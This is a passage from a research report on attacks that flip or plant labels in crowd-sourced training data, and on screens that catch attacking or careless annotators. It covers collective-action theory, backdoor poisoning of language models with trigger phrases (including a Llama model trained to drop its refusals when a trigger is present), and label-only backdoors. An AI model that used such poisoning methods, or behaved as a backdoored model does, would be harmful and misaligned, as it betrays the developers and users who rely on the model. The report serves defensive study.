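*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) presents a theory of how large a group must be to control a model's answer. The theory was meant for workers and consumers who use their own data to influence a platform, but the same mathematics applies to saboteurs. Each member puts a signal, such as an unusual symbol, into their text and gives the text the group's chosen label. The group succeeds if the model later gives that label to other texts with the signal.

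Let *m* be the group's share of the training examples. For any text *x* with the signal, the group wins if

m × P_group(x) > (1 − m) × P_honest(x) × Δ

Here P_group(x) and P_honest(x) are how common the text is in each side's data, and Δ is the largest lead that honest labels give another answer over the group's. Adding up the cases where the group could lose gives a lower limit on its success rate *S*:

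S ≥ 1 − ((1 − m) ÷ m) × ξ × Δ

where ξ is the share of honest examples that already contain the signal. This version, which Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, restate in a more general form, assumes a classifier that always picks the most common label for each text. Solving it for *m* gives the share that guarantees a chosen success rate:

m = ξΔ ÷ (ξΔ + 1 − S)

The next table uses a 90% success rate and assumes that all honest labels on the signal disagree with the group's (Δ = 1).

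| Honest examples containing the signal | Group share that guarantees 90% success |
|---|---|
| 9% | 47% |
| 1% | 9.1% |
| 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% |

Attackers would need almost half of the data for a signal as common as the GoEmotions keywords, but 2% for one as rare as the politician's name. They would need even less if honest annotators disagree with each other. With two possible labels, if 20% of honest labels already match the attackers' labels, Δ is 0.6 and the share needed for a signal in 1% of texts falls from 9.1% to 5.7%.

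The theory assumes that group members write their own texts, so they can put the signal into every example they contribute. Annotators have this advantage only if they can choose which texts they label or plant some of their own. Those who receive texts at random see a rare name no more often than other annotators do, so its rarity does not help them.

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory by training DistilBERT, the language model in the GoEmotions experiments, to predict skills from 25,000 freelancers' resumes. The group inserted an unusual dash every 20 words in its members' resumes and changed the labels. It consistently controlled the model's answer with well under 0.5% of the resumes (fewer than 125). When members changed only the text, they needed about 10% of the resumes in the target class to get that class among the predicted skills, and could not reliably make it the top prediction.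 Randomising some of the other labels made this much easier. Sentiment labels already contain a lot of disagreement, which could help attackers in the same way.

### What later studies add

In *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) show that a group's success can rise in steps as the group grows. The size it needs to get its chosen answer for a given combination of features depends on how many honest examples contain that combination and how strongly their labels favour another answer. A growing group therefore succeeds on these combinations one at a time.

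The simulation by Gauthier and colleagues is closer to opinion data than the resumes are. One million consumers rate cars as excellent, good, average or poor, and a group tries to make the platform rate certain SUVs as poor. The theory guarantees substantial influence at about 10% of consumers, but just under 5% was enough in the simulation. When the group only wanted to prevent an "excellent" rating, about 3% was enough. Gauthier and colleagues also find that the number of members matters as well as their share. A larger group can pool more data and estimate more accurately what everyone else will say, so a group with the same share can plan better on a larger platform.

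A larger group can lose its advantage if its members coordinate poorly. In tests on the resume data, Karan and colleagues had some members insert the wrong character or put it in the wrong place. In some settings, enough mistakes reduced the group's success from nearly 100% to below 60%. A group with 0.25% of the data and 10% of members making mistakes did better than one twice as large with 40% making mistakes. Crowd attackers have simpler instructions, since they only need to recognise a name and choose a label, but they can still miss texts.

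Other groups can also interfere. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) reports that in some cases a second group made the first up to 75% less effective. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) extends the theory to several groups. On a divisive political subject, rival attackers might partly cancel out each other's effects, though their labels would still be false.

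### When the number of examples matters

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, challenge the use of percentages altogether. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A successful attack would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise.

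The attack worked on every size of model with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack still worked when there was more than 20 times as much clean text.

Fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a model to a task, gave similar results. The researchers taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues also describe a 2023 attack by Wan and colleagues that is closer to sentiment analysis. About 100 poisoned examples were enough to make the language model T5 treat chosen words and phrases as negative.

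These experiments do not show that 250 false labels would ruin a sentiment classifier. The attackers wrote the poisoned examples themselves, and the behaviours they taught were simple. Further training on clean text weakened one of the attacks, and the researchers did not test whether the attacks on newly trained models would still work after realistic safety training.

### Why common words are harder to attack

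The trigger phrases in these studies are useful to attackers because the clean data contain little or nothing that contradicts the false examples. Adding ordinary text does not change this, so the number of false examples needed can stay the same as the dataset grows.

"Man" and "government" are different because genuine annotators also label texts containing them. Suppose "government" appears in 1% of texts and nobody honestly finds those texts negative. A dataset with 50,000 honest labels then has 500 on texts with the word, so attackers need more than 500 false labels to outnumber them. With 500,000 honest labels, they need more than 5,000. The number of false labels required grows with the dataset, while the required share stays the same. In GoEmotions, 250 false labels would be only about 1.4% of the annotations on keyword texts.

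This is a good reply for common words and randomly assigned texts, but attackers can look for rare subjects within common ones. For example, the word "government" may be common but rarely appear with the name of a small town. If the model learns to treat that combination separately, only the few honest labels on it counteract the false ones.

### Attacks that never label the trigger

Counting the labels on a trigger can also miss an attack completely. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) considered crowd annotators who can change the labels of images but not the images. None of the training images contains the trigger, so there are no labels on it to count.

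The researchers first trained a model using a standard backdoor attack, with the trigger added to some images, and recorded how its parameters changed. They then searched for false labels on the clean images that would change a new model's parameters in similar ways. Flipping 1,000 labels, or 2% of the CIFAR-10 image dataset, made the new model give the attackers' chosen answer for 99.4% of test images with the trigger, while its accuracy on normal images fell by only 1.8 points.

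This attack shows that labels on one kind of example can change a model's response to another, so the attackers' local share of labels doesn't fully explain the damage. But it takes far more skill than looking for a keyword, and the attackers must control exactly the right labels. The strongest results also assume that the attackers know the training images and the model, although the attack still worked with less knowledge. It is unclear how well the method would work on text, because a faint pattern can resemble details in many photographs, while a word that is missing from the training texts may have no equivalent in them.

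People with better motives can also benefit from choosing carefully which labels to flip. *Fairness for the People, by the People* (Ben-Dov, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) studies members of a minority who change only their own labels to make a classifier fairer. In an illustration with a simple model, 66 flips reduced a measure of unfairness by more than 75% and hardly changed the error rate. On real datasets, including one of online comments, it generally took fewer carefully chosen flips than random ones to achieve the same fairness. A larger group had more useful labels to choose from, but the benefit levelled off once its share reached about 30%.

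### Which quantity matters for which attack

| Attack | Quantity that matters most | Closest sentiment experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Making the model worse on all texts | False labels as a share of all labels | GoEmotions, experiment 1 |
| Targeting a common word when texts are assigned at random | Attackers' share of labels on those texts, usually close to their share of the crowd | GoEmotions, experiment 2 |
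| Targeting a rare subject when attackers can choose or add texts | Attackers' share of labels on that subject | Film reviews, with whole reviews added |
| Planting a trigger that has no honest labels | Number of poisoned examples | Wan and colleagues' attack on T5 |

These experiments do not show how attacks on rare subjects affect crowd-labelled sentiment data. Ferdinan and Kocoń tested only frequent keywords. The film-review attacks varied the local share, but each review had only one label, so they could not show how having several honest annotators per text would change the result.

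A direct test would keep attackers at 2% of the crowd and compare attacks on common words with attacks on names that appear in only a few texts. It would run each attack twice, once with texts assigned at random and once with attackers choosing their texts, and score the model separately on texts that contain the targeted word or name. If the local-share argument is right, the attack on rare names should fail under random assignment and succeed when attackers can choose. Adding honestly labelled texts that contain the name should then weaken the attack, while adding texts on other subjects should make little difference.

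## How many attackers get in, and what screening removes

Simulations usually assume that 10%, 30% or 50% of the annotators are attackers, but no known study measures what share of real annotators flip labels deliberately. Labels alone cannot reveal intent, and the records that might help are scarce. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) considered 22 datasets for a study of spam filters and could use only two. Most of the others did not identify their spammers, or their creators no longer had the spammers' labels.

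The evidence covers careless annotators, people who commit fraud to get paid, and a few campaigns of deliberate mislabelling. Only the campaigns are attacks in this report's sense, and nobody has published what share of labels came from them.

### Careless and fraudulent annotators

In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the psychologist Justin Sulik says that 5% to 10% of online survey data are likely to be junk, depending on the platform. He regards careless people as a bigger problem than bots. The two datasets that Fleisig and colleagues used had higher rates. In DICES-350, 123 annotators rated the same 350 items for harmful language, and the dataset's creators classified 19 of the annotators (15%) as spammers. In a survey of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, the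 researchers classified 40 of 207 respondents (19%) as spammers.

Fraudulent annotators lie about who they are, where they live or what they know. In *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All*, Jaffe, Moss and colleagues (2026) traced most of the bad data in online panels to fraudulent users outside the United States. In one test, they showed MTurk respondents with a history of poor data pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English. The Association for Psychological Science reports that 96% gave the Indian names, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. The researchers also interviewed suspicious respondents by video and found Facebook posts offering MTurk worker IDs for sale.

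Companies that hire people to train AI models have the same problem. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters posed as buyers and sellers of accounts at one such company, Outlier. One man said he prepared ten false accounts a day for work. Another, who managed a team of workers, said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. The reporters could not verify such claims, and one seller took $100 from them without handing over an account. Outlier told them it checks every contributor's identity and deactivates suspicious accounts.

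False identities give an attacker an easy way to gain a large share of a crowd. If one person added 40 accounts to a crowd of 82 genuine annotators, the size of the GoEmotions crowd, that person would control about a third of the accounts. But someone who buys an account to earn money has a reason to label well, since one worker told AlgorithmWatch that accounts were suspended for poor work. A false identity is therefore weak evidence of false labels.

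The threat of suspension does not deter all paid contributors. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) reports that a former manager at a subsidiary of Scale AI, Outlier's parent company, recalled receiving "800 spammers" in one team. The article draws on documents that *Inc.* magazine obtained about a project for Google in 2023 and 2024. Contributors submitted gibberish, false information and chatbot text, and some returned after the company removed them. Scale AI said the story was full of inaccuracies and that it removed spam before delivering data to customers. The article does not give the total number of people on the project, so we cannot calculate what share the 800 made up.

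### Deliberately false labels

The clearest cases come from services that learn from their users. Gmail's spam filter, for example, learns from people who mark messages as spam or not spam. Drawing on his work at Google, Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that spammers made at least four large attempts to mislead the filter between late November 2017 and early 2018 by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". This is large-scale label flipping, but he does not give the spammers' share of all reports.

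An older attempt targeted reCAPTCHA, which asked website visitors to type two distorted words to prove they were human. The system had the correct answer for one word and used people's answers to work out the other. In 2009, users of the forum 4chan wanted a program to vote automatically in an online poll by *Time* magazine. They repeatedly submitted one obscene word, hoping reCAPTCHA would accept it as the answer to the unknown words. Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009) and Hackaday's *Time's Poll Hacked* report that this failed.

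Attackers can also hire help, as Lasecki and colleagues did in their experiment. *Man vs. Machine* (2014) studied sites that paid people to carry out malicious campaigns on the Chinese social network Weibo. These studies show that willing people exist, but not how many work on an ordinary labelling project.

### AI systems in the annotator's place

An annotator can ask a chatbot for an answer, or an AI agent can complete the whole task. Researchers have measured both, mostly in surveys:

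- Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers with their records on the research platform Prolific.
- Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for signs of chatbot use in surveys with 250 participants.
- Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for automated respondents among 5,200 participants on ten platforms.

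| Study | What it counted | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1% | Not studied |
| Xu and Malkin | Answers with help from a chatbot | Under 10% | Over 80% |
| Gordon and colleagues | Automated respondents | At most 1% | 11–16% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different tasks. Sehgal and colleagues covered 712,930 submissions of all kinds, while higher estimates often come from single, writing-heavy tasks. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, puts reported chatbot use in such tasks at almost one third. The 1% figure could also be too low, because most of the 408 workers also used AI services other than ChatGPT, and the researchers could not see that use.

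Researchers disagree about how serious a threat fully automated respondents pose. The political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. That figure doesn't measure how many people use such agents. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) dispute the evidence that AI contamination is substantial. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

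Prolific also paid for the study by Gordon and colleagues and built its detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that, in tests, the detector recognised all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. Westwood objects that outside researchers cannot check the tool. The tests used five kinds of agent, so they are weak evidence of whether the detector would catch one built to avoid detection. On MTurk, the flagged respondents gave poor answers and resembled old-fashioned bots more than AI agents.

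A second team found higher rates. Respondents failed AI-detection tests 6% of the time on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on MTurk, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Verified humans failed about 2% of the time, so some of those failures must be false alarms. All these rates may soon be out of date. The records Sehgal and colleagues used end in February 2026, and Gordon told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

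Annotators who all ask the same chatbot to save time can mislead a developer even though they are not attackers, because they will tend to agree with each other and appear reliable. Attackers could use AI agents to run many accounts with less work.

### Are 10%, 30% and 50% realistic?

Ten per cent of the GoEmotions crowd is eight people, and a group that size could plausibly join a project that recruits openly and barely checks identities. Thirty per cent would be 24 or 25 people, and 50% would be 41. Groups this large are hard to imagine in a closed project with known, paid annotators unless someone organises the attackers or controls many accounts. On services that learn from user reports, attackers could reach these shares on a single post or product that few genuine users report.

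A few people can also account for most of the unwanted behaviour. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, the 21 workers with the most AI-assisted submissions (5% of the group) produced 64% of the total, though they weren't attackers.

### What five kinds of screen can see

Developers try to remove bad annotators with several kinds of check. Most of these checks produce very different results for constant flippers, who falsify every label they can, and occasional flippers, who falsify only some labels or only labels on certain texts.

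**Questions with known answers** are texts whose labels the developer already trusts. Suppose each annotator gets ten of these and fails if they get three or more wrong. Assume also that everyone makes honest mistakes on 5% of them, and that every tampered label is wrong.

| Annotator | Expected errors | Chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 5% | 1% |
| Tampers with every label | 100% | 100% |
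| Tampers with a quarter of labels | 29% | 58% |
| Tampers only with keyword texts (9% of texts) | 14% | 14% |

The test nearly always separates constant flippers from genuine annotators, but it misses most keyword attackers because few of the ten questions contain a keyword. For sentiment, the questions also have to be texts that almost everyone reads the same way. This means a sincere annotator with unusual views can pass, but the test doesn't measure how people label ambiguous comments.

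Checking **agreement with other annotators** exposes someone who labels every text negative, provided most texts are not negative. Someone who flips labels only occasionally, like the half-time saboteur described earlier, can go undetected. Traganitis and Giannakis's method groups annotators by their patterns of agreement. It combines the suspected group's labels into a single vote and adds that vote to the honest annotators' labels. Keeping the suspected group's labels in this form, rather than discarding them, limits the harm if the suspicion is wrong.

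**Label statistics** show how often each annotator uses each label. If genuine annotators mark 25% of texts as negative, a constant flipper who marks 100% as negative is obvious. A keyword attacker who falsifies labels on 9% of texts would mark about 32% as negative. Over 2,600 annotations, the GoEmotions average per annotator, that seven-point gap is too large to be chance, but it could easily reflect an honest difference in labelling habits.

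**Account data** include identity documents, location, payment details, past approval rates and the time spent on each task. Most of these look the same for constant and occasional flippers because they describe the account, not its labels. They are most useful for finding multiple accounts with the same owner. Past approval rates are of very little use. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. They also paid for all 60 AI-assisted submissions where the instructions had clearly prohibited AI.

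Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) found in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* that records of how people type can reveal pasted text. These records are less useful for sentiment labels, which take only a click. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included answers such as choices or ratings, which Prolific's detector for chatbot text does not check.

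Behavioural records also become less useful when people change how they behave. The detectors in *Man vs. Machine* were 95% to 99% accurate at recognising hired workers on Weibo, but much less reliable once the workers adapted.

Reviewing influential annotators means checking the people who supply the most labels or whose labels change the results most. Someone who supplies many labels and always flips them would be near the top of the list, but someone who flips labels occasionally might appear only if the developer measured influence separately for each subject.

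Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute. In the earlier example, where two attackers among ten annotators supplied half of the labels, a limit of 100 labels per person would cut their share to 20%. The limit fails if each attacker has several accounts. Bursztein also suggests comparing each new model with the previous one and testing it on a trusted set of examples before release. These checks can reveal damage even when the developer cannot tell who caused it, if the trusted set covers the targeted subject.

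Screening contributions by their content has not worked well against a different attack, in which planted examples make a model reveal other people's training data. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026), even the best filter missed most of these examples.

### A screen at work: Reddit comments about Brexit

Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026) describe screening in unusual detail in *Brexit Means Brexit*. They had eight MTurk workers label each Reddit post or comment as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither, and kept the majority label. They measured agreement as the share of labels that matched the majority, counting only texts on which at least five of the eight workers agreed.

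Agreement was 0.7975 in the best test batch, but only 0.746 and 0.710 in the first two full batches of 1,000 texts each. The researchers looked into the drop and found that several prolific workers had not read the texts, but had labelled at random or followed a fixed pattern to finish quickly. All of these workers had approval rates of at least 98% and at least 1,000 completed tasks. The researchers explain that people who post tasks on MTurk are reluctant to reject bad work because they fear bad reviews.

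Rizoiu and colleagues call these workers "malicious" but describe carelessness. The workers wanted to save effort, and nothing suggests that they wanted to change the model. The case shows how much a few busy annotators can damage a dataset, but it isn't evidence of an attack.

The researchers calculated how often each worker's labels matched the majority of the other seven. They removed everyone below 25% and had the affected texts relabelled. Agreement rose to 0.866 and 0.908.

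| | First batch, before | First batch, after | Second batch, before | Second batch, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on texts that passed the filter | 0.746 | 0.866 | 0.710 | 0.908 |
| Agreement on all texts | 0.671 | 0.757 | 0.597 | 0.716 |
| Texts the filter discarded | 28% | 34% | 57% | 68% |

The improvement is real but smaller than it looks from the headline figures. In the second batch, the score of 0.908 covers only the texts that passed the filter, a third of the total. Agreement on all texts was 0.716, slightly below the 0.740 in the best test batch. Removing annotators because they disagree also raises agreement automatically, whether or not the remaining labels are right.

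The 25% limit also treats different habits very differently. In the final dataset, 78% of texts are "neither", 18% are anti-Brexit and 4% are pro-Brexit. With that mix, workers who never read the texts would get roughly these scores:

| Habit | Labels matching the majority | Removed? |
|---|---|---|
| Always "pro-Brexit" | 4% | Yes |
| Always "anti-Brexit" | 18% | Yes |
| Random choice | 33% | Usually not |
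| Always "neither" | 78% | No |

A constant flipper who pushed one side of the debate would fail this test. An occasional flipper who falsified half of their labels and matched the majority on 80% of the rest would still score about 40% and pass.

For later batches, the researchers admitted only workers who had given at least 20 labels and matched the majority on at least half of them. This stricter rule would stop most random clickers, since someone guessing on 20 texts has about a 9% chance of reaching 50%. It would still admit a worker who always chose "neither".

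They had also tried an unpaid entrance test of ten texts. Of the 47 workers who took one version, 11 reached the 80% pass mark. So few qualified that the batch remained almost entirely unlabelled, and the researchers abandoned the test. A strict screen can leave a project without enough annotators.

### When filters remove the wrong people

Fleisig and colleagues tested whether common filters remove spammers or just people who disagree. They scored annotators in three ways. MACE estimates how often each person gives the true answer instead of following a spamming habit. CrowdTruth scores each person's agreement with others, with a smaller penalty for disagreement on ambiguous items. The third score is each annotator's average Cohen's kappa with everyone else. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring annotators one by one and compared the results with the known spammers and with random removal.

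A filter that removes nobody classifies every genuine annotator correctly, which gives it an accuracy of 85% on DICES-350 and 81% on the MTurk survey. No filter was more accurate than that on the survey. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa were slightly more accurate when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and were most accurate at 2% to 4%. CrowdTruth soon became less accurate than removing nobody.

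The filters also generally reduced the variety of opinions in the remaining data, and CrowdTruth reduced it most. As the filters removed more annotators, the average label on each item moved away from the average among genuine annotators. On the survey, this error changed little until a filter had removed about 5% of annotators, and then it grew. Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend removing fewer than 5%.

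To understand the failures, they replaced real spammers with simulated ones. "Random" spammers chose answers by chance, while "fixed" spammers always gave the most common answer in the dataset.

| Filter | Random spammers | Fixed spammers, DICES-350 | Fixed spammers, MTurk survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | Better than removing nobody | Perfect | Worse than removing nobody |
| CrowdTruth | Better than removing nobody | No better than removing nobody | Worse than removing nobody |
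| Cohen's kappa | Better than removing nobody | No better than removing nobody | Worse than removing nobody |

All three filters work against random answers, but most of the real spammers looked like genuine annotators. The few who stood out gave unusually uniform answers. Someone who always gives the most common answer agrees with others fairly often, so a filter based on agreement will keep them and may remove a sincere dissenter instead. MACE failed on the survey because most questions had the same most common answer, which made spammers who always gave that answer look highly competent.

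These results come from two datasets, and the researchers could have made mistakes when classifying the spammers. The results also concern spam, not deliberate label flipping. Agreement filters would find an attacker who always chose an unpopular label more easily than the simulated fixed spammers, but they would probably have more trouble finding one who flipped labels only on texts containing a keyword.

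The 5% limit also means that the developer can remove only six people from DICES-350. Even if all six were spammers, 13 of the 19 would remain, or 11% of the crowd. Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding test questions and information such as time spent on the task, because labels alone do not separate spammers from other annotators well enough.

### What a good screen leaves behind

Suppose a crowd of 100 has 10 attackers, and a screen catches 80% of attackers but wrongly flags 10% of genuine annotators. It removes 8 attackers and 9 genuine annotators, so more than half of the people it removes are genuine. That leaves 2 attackers among 83 people, which lowers the attacker share from 10% to 2.4%.

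In general, if the screen catches a fraction *s* of attackers and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of genuine annotators, the attacker share after screening is

m(1 − s) ÷ [m(1 − s) + (1 − m)(1 − f)]

The next table applies the same screen to other crowds of 100.

| Attackers before | Attackers removed | Genuine annotators removed | Attacker share after | Flagged people who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
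| 1 | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.2% | 7% |
| 10 | 8 | 9 | 2.4% | 47% |
| 30 | 24 | 7 | 8.7% | 77% |
| 50 | 40 | 5 | 18.2% | 89% |

When attackers are rare, nearly all the annotators the screen flags are honest. Whether to use the screen therefore depends on how common attackers are, which the developer usually doesn't know.

Whether screening is worthwhile also depends on how much harm the attackers would do. In the earlier illustration of a text-only model whose attackers always tamper, 10% attackers lower average R² by about 0.01, so screening could recover at most that much while discarding a tenth of the honest labels. With 30% attackers, screening would reduce the loss from about 0.11 to 0.01, which is well worth losing the seven genuine annotators. If attackers target a rare subject, screening could be worthwhile even at 2%, but only if it finds attackers who label everything else honestly. A screen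 that detects 80% of constant flippers may detect almost none of these attackers.

The nine genuine annotators removed in the example are unlikely to be a random selection. Suppose 15 of the 90 genuine annotators sincerely hold minority views, and all nine come from this group because the screen measures agreement. Dissenters then fall from 17% of the genuine annotators to 7%, and the model learns a false picture of how people read the texts, even though the screen has removed most of the attackers.

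Removing annotators only when two different screens flag them protects more genuine annotators. If the screens have the error rates above and make their mistakes independently, 64% of attackers but only 1% of genuine annotators will fail both. In the crowd with 10 attackers, this removes about six attackers and one genuine annotator, leaving an attacker share of 3.9%. Two screens that both measure agreement would not make independent mistakes, because they would flag the same dissenters. Using one screen based on labels and another based on account data comes closer to independence. Instead of removing doubtful annotators, developers can also give their labels less weight or use a personalised model.
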